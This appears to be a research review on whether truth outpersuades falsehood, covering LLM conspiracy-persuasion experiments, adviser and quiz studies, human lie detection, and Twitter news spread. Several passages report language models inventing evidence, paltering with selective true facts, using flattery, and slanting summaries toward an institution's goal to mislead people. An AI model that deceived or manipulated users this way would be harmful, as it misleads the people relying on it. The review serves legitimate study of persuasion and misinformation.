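*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. A language model then argued, at random, either for or against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. Participants typically sent four or five messages during the conversation.

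An automated fact-check with web access rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth. The truth advantage here is the average fall in belief when the model argued against the theories, minus the average rise when it argued for them.

In the first experiment, the arguer was a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a truth advantage of −1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.0 to 1.0, so if truth had any advantage, it was small. Beliefs started at 55 on average, which left less room to rise than to fall. The rise covered 30% of the available room, and the fall covered 22%.

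The averages don't show how differently individuals moved. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points towards its side, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Small movements were more common when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, and convinced a smaller number to abandon one almost completely. Part of the gap in large movements could be due to the scale, because anyone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points. But the same pattern appeared in the later experiments.

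Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them (4.1 vs. 3.8 out of 5) and as containing more new information. One reason may be that participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so the model arguing against a theory had to contradict them. The experiment therefore compared the truth with falsehoods that already appealed to the judge.

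After hearing the case for a theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked with a second model, which had the whole transcript and the first model's instructions and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, one participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence and fell to 10% after the correction.

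These corrections show that the new beliefs were easy to undo within minutes. But participants had just learned that the first model might have deceived them, and people misled outside an experiment rarely get such a warning. The corrections therefore don't show that true claims are more persuasive than false ones when people hear both.

### Arguing for a false conclusion with true statements

The standard GPT-4o still had its safeguards, but it argued for the theories in 97% of conversations and was about as persuasive as the retrained version. In the third experiment, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments for either side. In the fourth, they tested leading models from four companies and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table gives results for every model except GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

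| Arguer | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | Fall in belief | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 27% | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 23% | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 6% | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

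When GPT-4o argued against the theories, it made fewer false claims: 12% without safeguards, 4.5% in the standard version and 4% when instructed to be truthful. That instruction cut by about two-thirds the rise in belief when GPT-4o argued for the theories, but hardly changed the fall when it argued against them.

Some of this happened because the model changed sides. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory truthfully, it didn't try. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the researchers compared only conversations where the model would have followed either instruction, the truth advantage shrank to 3.1 points. So about half of the 6.4-point advantage came from the model failing to argue its side, and the rest came from true statements making a weaker case for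 a false conclusion.

That weaker case still persuaded people. An arguer can pick true facts that suggest a false conclusion and leave out the context, as the furnace salesman did with his one accurate chart. This is known as *paltering*. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment with the most accurate claims. Where the model argued for the theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A fact-checker who tested each sentence separately would have found little wrong in many of these conversations.

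Models also gained little by lying more. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made false claims about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and raised belief by less, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that gives the truth an advantage by refusing to argue for falsehoods, but that advantage doesn't come from the judges.

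Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the percentage of people who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 points, and the percentage who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After a model argued for the theory, the percentage who would post in its favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory shifted the posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

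Changes in belief can't explain this asymmetry, since it was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about spreading a claim that might turn out to be false, because doing so could damage their reputation. The posts were imaginary, so the difference might be smaller for real ones.

### Reasoning questions and the judge's confidence

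Everyone in the conspiracy experiments started out unsure. Jones and colleagues tested both unsure and confident judges by having advisers argue against their answers to reasoning questions. In the first two experiments, judges' average confidence was above 90% on the questions discussed in the earlier conversations, but only 21% to 23% on the question discussed in the last one. The next table shows how often the adviser won over a judge who had initially disagreed.

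| Judge and adviser | Persuaded of a true answer | Persuaded of a false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure judge, GPT-4.5 (Experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | −6 points |
| Confident judge, GPT-4.5, first conversation (Experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% | 27 points |
| Confident judge, GPT-4.5, first four conversations without feedback (Experiment 3) | 81% | 48% | 33 points |
| Confident judge, bare answer with no argument, without feedback (Experiment 3) | 25% | 32% | −7 points |
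| Confident judge, GPT-5, last conversation (Experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Confident judge, human adviser, last conversation (Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

True answers had no advantage with unsure judges, and the small lead for false answers could easily be chance. In the first experiment, 51% of these judges had the right answer before the conversation and 47% had it afterward. In the fourth experiment, where judges were confident, accuracy rose from 50% to 61% in the last conversation.

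True answers had no lead when the message gave no argument, so their plausibility alone can't explain the advantage, and something in the conversation must have favored the truth. But the adviser's track record could also have affected these four conversations. In the first, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-4.5 persuaded 65% of judges when it argued for true answers and 59% when it argued for false ones, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

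Jones and colleagues therefore pooled the 677 model conversations in which the adviser's past accuracy could not interfere. Models persuaded 81% of judges when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The researchers estimate the advantage of arguing for the truth at about 1 point for a judge who began 50% confident and 17 points for one who began 90% confident.

Nearly all of this change came from judges who began with the right answer. The estimated chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. For judges who began with the wrong answer, the chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77%. The drops probably differ because people who are sure of a correct answer often know a fact or principle that the false argument contradicts, while people who are sure of a wrong answer learn from the argument where they went wrong.

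This protection covers only some of what people ask about. Participants gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask for advice when they don't know something. Participants who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others. Those who reported enjoying effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

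Human advisers had about twice the truth advantage of GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the human advantage came from advisers who had to argue against their own initial answer. Their truth advantage was 48 points, while advisers who defended their initial answer had an advantage of 13 points, close to GPT-5's.

GPT-5 may be better than an amateur at defending an answer it would reject. But some of its advantage when arguing for true answers may still come from believing them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive in debates when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs.

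Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in each conversation. Advisers with true answers used more mathematics and appealed more often to general principles, which a careful judge can check. But after accounting for the other tactics, only flattery and misleading statements were associated with greater success. The study didn't assign tactics at random, and flattery may sometimes follow agreement instead of causing it. But flattery predicted success even when the adviser used it in its opening message.

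### Quizzes with money at stake

Judges in the experiments by Jones and colleagues earned nothing for correct answers, so some may not have tried very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a quiz, with a reward for correct answers. The quiz had ten questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader during the quiz, another 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had been told to argue for.

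Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. In a follow-up that replaced the forecasting questions with ones on finance and conspiracy theories, the figures for the model DeepSeek v3 were 91.9% and 34.7%. These are truth advantages of 43, 50 and 57 points, but much of each existed before anyone argued. People who took the first quiz without a persuader chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%, a gap of 40 points.

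Measured as the change from that starting point, though, false arguments had at least as much effect as true ones. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction. In the study that tested DeepSeek, 75.3% of people answered correctly alone, and DeepSeek raised that figure by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5.

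However, as Liu, Salvi and colleagues note, a quiz taker who is already right 70% of the time has less room to improve than to get worse. Relative to the room available, Claude corrected 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled 22% of those that would have been right. Human persuaders corrected 26% and spoiled 11%, while DeepSeek corrected 34% and spoiled 23%. By this measure, truth has an advantage of 10 to 19 points. Jones and colleagues used the same kind of measure in their experiments, where they counted how many people switched.

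The calculation is rough, partly because the published figures don't quite agree. When Claude argued for the right answer, the share of quiz takers who followed it should equal the share who answered correctly, but the paper reports that 88.6% followed it and 82.4% answered correctly. Using 88.6% would about double Claude's truth advantage. Even a real gap in switching might not come from better arguments. People who would have been wrong alone were probably less sure on average than those who would have been right, and unsure people are easier to move in either direction.

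Quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. With each question, the share who followed Claude fell by 1.6 percentage points when it argued for a wrong answer and by 0.5 points when it argued for a right one, though the second decline could be due to chance. Over ten questions, the truth advantage therefore grew by about 10 points. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start, whichever answer they promoted.

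One explanation is that people noticed the models were misleading them. In an exploratory analysis, Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that the rate at which quiz takers followed Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. The rate barely changed with human persuaders. The models' repetitive style may also have put people off.

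The second experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests the opposite. Without feedback on the correct answers, participants followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times (89% and 90%). They were less likely to accept the false claims when they were confident, but they didn't hold those claims against the adviser later. The quiz had more rounds and paid for accuracy, either of which might have made its participants more suspicious.

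### Whether human liars persuade less

People generally expect lies to be less convincing than the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, tested this by having 100 students each record two 30-second videos. In one, the student described a real story from the front page of the *New York Times*, and in the other, a story the student had just made up. Online viewers were paid for correctly guessing whether a story was real. Students earned $10 for each video that convinced a viewer it was.

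The students predicted that viewers would believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers actually believed 56% and 52%, so the students' average prediction was about right for the false videos but too high for the true ones. True videos had a 4-point advantage, a quarter of what the students expected, and Gneezy and Serra-Garcia describe the two kinds of message as similarly persuasive.

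Older research found a similarly small advantage. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special equipment. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, a truth advantage of 8 percentage points. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. If so, a liar who sounds competent has a good chance of going undetected, and language models nearly always sound competent.

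The mistaken belief still affects how much people lie. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let students choose which video to record and offered $20 for a convincing false one and $10 for a convincing true one. Two-thirds chose to tell the truth. When the payment no longer depended on convincing anybody, only 18% did. Overconfidence in the truth can't be the whole reason, because the students' own average predictions implied an expected payment of about $10.20 for a false video and $6.70 for a true one. The researchers explain the choices by combining overconfidence with a moderate dislike of lying and of risk. The need to persuade reduced the number of lies without making the remaining ones less believable.

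The 4-point advantage in the videos is much smaller than the 32-point advantage for Jones and colleagues' human advisers. The liars' tasks differed. A student could invent any news story, and the viewer had no prior opinion about it and couldn't ask questions. An adviser had to defend a particular wrong answer to a physics or logic question, to someone who had confidently chosen the other answer and could press for reasons. People seem to give away little by their manner when they lie, but many struggle to find good reasons for a specific false claim.

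### Why the results differ

Much of the variation in truth's advantage makes sense if judges need something to check an argument against. Viewers of the news videos had nothing, and people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory or a physics question had little. In most of these cases, truth's advantage was at most a few points. Truth usually had a clear advantage when confident judges talked with the arguer. Quiz takers, who could answer most questions alone, probably fall somewhere in between. Even a confident judge who gets only a hint has no reasoning to examine, which would explain why the advantage disappeared in that case.

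The truth advantage also depends on what the arguer may say. An unsure judge can't tell an invented fact from a real one, so a model that is free to invent can supply as much apparent evidence for a false claim as for a true one. Instructing the model to use only true statements removed some of the invented evidence, and a truth advantage appeared even though the judges were just as unsure as before. In debates and consultancies, verified quotes also limit invented evidence, and they do so more reliably than the instruction.

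These explanations rest mostly on comparisons between experiments that also differed in their topics, models and participants. Costello and colleagues studied only people who were unsure, so their results can't show whether a firm disbeliever would resist an argument for a conspiracy theory more than a firm believer would resist an argument against it. Jones and colleagues did vary confidence, but on puzzles with little emotional weight, and they always allowed the models to lie. Gemini 3 Pro is also an exception, because it moved its judges 9 points further towards the truth than away from it, even though they were unsure and it was free to invent evidence.

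## Written messages: what convinces and what gets shared

Unlike someone talking with a chatbot, readers of a news article or a social media post usually can't question the writer, but they can pass the message on. Psychologists often ask readers whether they believe a message, while researchers who study social media usually count how often users share it. True messages can do better than false ones on one of these measures and worse on the other.

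### Messages written to be true

Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, measured both outcomes in four experiments with 4,607 participants. In two experiments, writers tried to convince readers of a claim with a short message. In the other two, they tried to attract as much attention as possible. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote them in the other. The researchers told some writers to use information they believed was true, told others to use information they believed was false, and let the rest write whatever they liked. Other people then rated the messages.

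In all four experiments, readers found the truthful messages more persuasive and were more willing to share them. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) reports that false messages often left readers believing the claim less than before.

Persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed, while sharing depended mainly on whether it stirred positive emotions and encouraged people to interact with each other.

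Writers who could say anything mostly told the truth, and readers rated their persuasive messages almost as truthful as those of writers told to be honest. Writers seeking attention were slightly less truthful, but this didn't make readers more interested in sharing their messages. Similarly, when a convincing lie paid the same as a convincing true story, 94% of the students who recorded news videos for Gneezy and Serra-Garcia chose to tell a true story.

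### What "written to be true" controls for

Fay and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, so the honest and dishonest writers should have been equally skilled on average. But the instructions changed the information in a message, not the claim it supported. The experiments therefore compare true and false reasons for believing a claim, and don't strictly measure whether true claims are easier to argue persuasively than false ones. For example, somebody arguing that a city needs a tram line could cite a real traffic survey or an invented one, whether or not the city needs the tram.

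The dishonest writers also had less freedom than most liars, who can keep every true statement that helps and add a falsehood only where they need one. Writers who must use information they believe is false lose that true material, and their messages may fail for that reason.

In the video experiment, where students could invent any news event, the advantage of true stories was only 4 percentage points. People expect a much larger one. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia described three everyday conversations, such as a guest praising a friend's cooking, to 1,011 Americans. The respondents predicted that listeners would believe the same words 19 to 26 points more often when they were true.

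The result about perceived truth is also hard to interpret, because readers rated each message for both truthfulness and persuasiveness, and a reader convinced by a message will naturally call it true. Even if seeming true does make a message more persuasive, false messages that seem true benefit equally, so true messages have an advantage only when readers can tell them from false ones.

### Misleading people with true statements

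Paltering can also work in written articles. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write positive and negative articles, each relying on selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications.

This design separates the effect of an article's slant from the effect of lying. Suppose readers of the positive version rate the subject 60 out of 100, and readers of the negative version rate it 45. The slant then makes a difference of 15 points. If lies persuade better than facts, that difference should be larger between the two fabricated articles than between the two factual ones. Allen and colleagues found that lying had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of selecting true statements from mainstream news reports.

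A study that checks the accuracy of an article's sentences, but not of the impression it leaves, will count misleading but accurate messages as true, however false the beliefs they spread. The results above therefore do not show that true and false messages do equally well.

The finding seems to conflict with Costello and colleagues' study of conversations about conspiracy theories, in which telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut its success in promoting the theories by more than half. The difference may lie in what the arguer had to defend, since lying should help most when few true facts support a position. Few support the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, but plenty usually support a favorable or unfavorable opinion of a company.

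Language models slant accurate information even when nobody asks them to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 versions of leading and smaller models on 160 imaginary decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each decision came with three facts in favor and three against. The model wrote a neutral summary, then another as an employee of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up.

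The models rarely dropped the unfavorable facts. At worst, they left out the equivalent of one more in about every eleven summaries. Instead, they moved the favorable facts forward and softened the unfavorable ones. The share of pairs in which a favorable fact came before an unfavorable one rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. All 12 models also shifted their wording towards the institution's goal, in the way that "just $8,900" makes a maximum cost of $8,900 sound small. Giannouris and colleagues didn't measure how readers reacted, so the size of the effect on beliefs is unknown.

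People also choose which true facts to share. In an experiment by Ndiaye (2026), 1,200 American adults decided whether to send verified immigration statistics to people who had the numbers wrong. Participants sent the statistics more than 80% of the time, but were about 8 percentage points more likely to send one that suited their own politics. Someone who relied on senders from one political side would therefore have received a slightly slanted set of accurate facts.

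### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence that false claims do better than true ones concerns sharing. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied claims rated by six fact-checking organisations. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to a fact-check, found the post each reply answered, and collected all its retweets. A post and its retweets form a *cascade*. The data cover about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

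True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The difference was largest for political news. Accounts that spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average and were less active, so the popularity of those accounts can't explain why false stories spread further. After adjusting for differences between accounts, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Automated accounts sped up both kinds of story about equally.

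These figures describe posts that spread unusually widely. When DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, they had to remove 84,221 cascades, about two-thirds of the total, because nobody had retweeted the original post.

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false stories spread because they were more novel. To test this, they:

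1. picked about 5,000 users who had spread rumours;
2. collected a sample of the posts each user could have seen in the 60 days before retweeting one;
3. used a statistical model to describe every post as a mixture of 200 topics;
4. measured how far the rumour's mixture was from those of the earlier posts.

False rumours differed more than true ones from what users had been seeing. This difference shows that the subject was new to users, but not that the claim surprised them, so the researchers also counted emotional words in the replies. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, though some of the disgusted users may have been rejecting the claim. Replies to true stories expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim that novelty caused the retweets, and false stories could have differed from true ones in other ways that affected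 sharing.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories travelled through longer chains of users and branched more. This suggested that falsehood, unlike truth, spreads from person to person instead of through a few popular accounts. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested this by comparing only cascades with the same number of users, and the structural differences between true and false news disappeared. Differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained, so the method can detect such differences when they exist.

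Large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they are about. If false stories are simply more *infectious*, meaning that each person who shares one prompts more people to share it, they will also produce larger and deeper cascades. Small differences in infectiousness can have large effects. In the simplest model, each sharer prompts *R* others on average, and if *R* is below 1,

average cascade size = 1 / (1 − *R*)

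With *R* at 0.5, the average cascade has 2 users. Raise *R* by 70%, to 0.85, and it has nearly 7.

False stories in the data still reached more people. But their extra depth and branching aren't further evidence that truth is at a disadvantage, since stories that are shared more also spread deeper and branch more. To explain the pattern, researchers need to explain only why people were more likely to share each false story.

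The depth figures are also less certain than they look. Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster, even if the user found the post through somebody else. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had to infer the chains of sharing from who followed whom and when they retweeted. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt the cascades under nine other sets of assumptions. For cascades with more than about 100 users, two reconstructions typically had less than a fifth of their links in common, and the cascades' depth changed with the assumptions. The number of people who retweeted a story doesn't depend on these assumptions.

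### Which stories people fact-check

A post entered the Twitter data only if somebody replied with a link to a fact-check. People rarely reply to routine news that way, so the true stories in the sample were mostly ones that somebody found doubtful. The study therefore compares false rumours with true rumours, not with ordinary news.

Vosoughi and colleagues checked whether the result came from fact-checkers' choices of which stories to cover. Three students investigated 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the false ones again spread further. This is good evidence about rumours, but an algorithm designed to detect rumours had picked the cascades, so everyday news was still mostly missing.

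Other samples give the opposite result. Among posts that volunteers had checked in Birdwatch, a Twitter pilot program, misleading ones got an estimated 37% fewer retweets than the rest (*Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, 2022). The volunteers tended to check posts from accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers more often covered claims from less influential users. *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit* (Bond and Garrett, 2023) found that posts with a comment confirming them got more engagement than posts with a comment refuting them. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours got more shares each than false ones. They consider it inconclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became so common.

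Researchers can avoid relying on fact-checkers' choices by classifying the outlet instead of the story. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* describes a study that did this on seven social media platforms. On all seven, whatever the platform's political leaning, posts linking to lower-quality outlets got more engagement than posts linking to higher-quality ones. However, a lower-quality outlet can publish true stories, and its headlines may attract attention for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

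### Outrage

One such reason is moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at something people consider wrong. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. They counted a link as misinformation if professional raters considered its source unreliable. Across four Twitter datasets, the odds that replies contained outrage were on average 1.9 times as high for these links as for links from reliable sources. Links that provoked outrage were also shared more, whether or not the source was reliable.

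On Facebook, links with more angry reactions also had more shares from people who hadn't opened them. Other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern, so anger isn't the only feeling that leads people to share before reading. Sharing could also cause some of these correlations, because a widely shared post gets more replies and is more likely to have an angry one among them.

The researchers therefore ran two experiments with headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In one, 730 people said how willing they would be to share each headline, and in the other, 745 people rated how accurate each one was. On average, people rated the true headlines as more accurate but were about as willing to share the false ones. Outrage made people more willing to share both kinds and had no clear effect on how well they told true from false. Each person saw only 20 headlines,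 so that last estimate is imprecise, and a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

Newer experiments suggest that anger affects sharing more than disgust does. *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China led by Xiaozhe Peng of Shenzhen University. In one, 116 students read false headlines about moral wrongdoing. Students who first rated their own anger were more willing to share headlines from unreliable sources than students who rated their disgust or did neither. Disgust had no such effect, even though replies to false stories on Twitter had expressed more disgust than replies to true ones.

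In the last experiment, 63 students wrote about a memory that made them angry and then decided whether to share true and false headlines. Peng's team fitted a model in which a person gradually accumulates evidence and decides once it reaches a threshold. Anger lowered the threshold, so students decided faster and on less evidence, but it didn't change their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The experiment was small and measured willingness to share rather than actual sharing.

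Fay and colleagues found that positive emotion drove sharing, but their participants read messages that people or a model had written for the experiment, rather than headlines chosen for how much outrage they provoked. Their finding is compatible with these results because joy and anger can both make people want to share a message.

### What counting shares rewards

People sometimes share a story they know is false. *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines* (Effron, Qiu and Shulman, 2026) found that thinking about the ethics of sharing made people less inclined to pass on headlines they recognized as fake news. A reminder to check the facts would do little for people who already know a story is false. McLoughlin and colleagues speculate that outrage also offers an excuse, because a user caught sharing a falsehood can say it would be outrageous if true. Without such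 an excuse, people may hold back, as participants in the chatbot experiments did when asked to post in favor of a conspiracy theory.

A message can therefore be widely shared because it is new, makes people angry or gives them something to talk about, even if they don't believe it. Share counts also leave out the readers a message fails to convince or makes more doubtful. Suppose 100 people read each of two messages. The first convinces 30 of them, and one shares it. The second convinces 5 and leaves 20 others more doubtful, but 8 share it, some of them to complain. The second message is far less convincing but gets eight times as many shares, so a platform that promotes widely shared posts will show it to many more people.

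The two measures can also disagree because experiments usually report averages, while the most striking results from Twitter concern the few posts that spread widely. Suppose every message has a score for how much people want to share it. True messages average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. False ones average 45, but with a standard deviation of 20, because their writers can invent anything. The typical true message scores higher, but if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, 4% of the false messages score above 80, compared with about 0.13% of the true ones. With equal numbers of each, about 30 false messages would score above 80 for every true one.

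Fay and colleagues found that true messages are more shareable, while Vosoughi and colleagues found that the biggest cascades were false. Both findings could hold if false messages vary more in their appeal, which neither study measured. Acerbi's point that reality doesn't constrain misinformation is a reason to expect this greater variation. Researchers could test for it by comparing the most appealing messages of each kind as well as the average ones.

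## How people test what they are told

Psychologists disagree about how well people tell true claims from false ones. Some think people are constantly on guard against deception, while others think people believe nearly everything they hear.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes the best-known case for the first view. It argues that people have a set of mental checks, called *epistemic vigilance*, for deciding whether to believe what others say.

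### Why listeners need to check

Listeners usually want true and useful information, but speakers do best by saying whatever has the effect they want, true or not. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it helped them, and listeners would eventually stop listening. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, take this argument from biology, where a system of signals lasts only if both senders and receivers benefit. Some signals are hard to fake, such as a deer's antlers, which only a strong animal has the resources to grow. Most of what people say has no such guarantee of honesty, so listeners have to evaluate it.

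Suppose a listener gains 1 point by believing a true claim and loses 3 by believing a false one, and that 60% of the claims she hears are true. If she believes everything, she loses 0.6 points per claim on average. If she accepts 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, she gains 0.36. With *q* as the share of claims that are true, and *t* and *f* as the rates at which she accepts true and false ones, listening pays when

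*qt* > 3(1 − *q*)*f*

Suppose a listener gains one point for believing a true claim and loses three for believing a false one. If 60% of the claims she hears are true, she comes out ahead only if she is more than twice as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. If 90% are true, she gains an average of 0.6 points per claim by believing everything. The fact that people still listen to each other therefore shows only that they are vigilant enough for the people they usually deal with, not that they could resist a determined liar.

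### Checks on the speaker and on the message

People test what they are told partly by judging whether the speaker is competent and means well, and the answers can vary with the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is reliable about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. By age three, children prefer informants who have been right before, and by four they expect a dishonest informant to say false things.

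Adults also use shortcuts. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had unlimited time to look. This agreement shows that snap judgments are consistent, not that they are accurate.

Listeners also check the message itself. A listener has to bring related beliefs to mind to understand a sentence, so noticing a conflict with them takes little extra effort. Suppose she believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells her that he is 22. Hardly anybody qualifies that young, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect the listener to accept whichever conclusion requires less change to her other beliefs.

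This check detects only conflict with what the listener already believes. It favors true claims when her relevant beliefs are true, but it can't catch a lie about something she knows nothing about. That fits the conversation experiments, in which true claims fared better with confident judges than with unsure ones.

### Arguing for one side, judging the other

A speaker can also give reasons to a listener who won't take a claim on trust. In another example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara, who thinks he does, points out that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy accepts this and sees that a girlfriend there would explain it. Barbara gets her claim accepted by using Andy's own check for conflicts. This should be easier with true claims, because a false claim is more likely to conflict with something the listener knows.

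Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with others. Their *argumentative theory* predicts that people will look for arguments that support their own side and won't try very hard, since others will object to weak ones. The theory also predicts that they will evaluate other people's arguments more carefully, because accepting a bad one can hurt them. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber call the production of reasons "biased and lazy" and the evaluation of other people's reasons much more objective and demanding.

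There is good evidence that people find arguments against views they disagree with more readily than against their own. When researchers asked people to defend their views on questions such as why children fail at school, most didn't anticipate counterarguments. But when mock jurors who had reached a verdict heard a different verdict, nearly all of them could find arguments against the one they heard.

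However, people can find fault with the other side's arguments without judging them fairly. Better evidence comes from a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, who gave students either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam. Among students who would have had to take the exam, the strong arguments were much more persuasive than the weak ones. Evans (2011) replies in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people came to use it for private reflection and decisions too. The truth advantage depends on how people judge arguments now, whichever account of how reasoning evolved is right.

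### Groups in which one person is right

The best evidence that people recognise good arguments comes from puzzles. In the *Wason selection task*, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 10% of people solve it alone, but in a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% did so after discussing it in small groups.

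Psychologists call this pattern *truth wins*, because one group member who understands the problem can usually convince the rest. According to Mercier and Sperber, the transcripts show that most people change their minds only once they see why they were wrong, rather than simply deferring to whoever seems cleverest. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, including specialists, expect discussion to help less than it does (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

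The member who is right might also win by sounding confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by removing the speaker. They gave 42 people in Paris three puzzles. One asks for the price of a ball that is $1 cheaper than a bat, when the two sell for $1.10 as a pair. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Each participant then read a short printed argument that somebody else had given. When the argument contradicted their answer, participants corrected 18 of 40 wrong answers and abandoned none of 35 right ones. Tone of voice and other signs of confidence can't explain this truth advantage of 45 percentage points, because they were absent.

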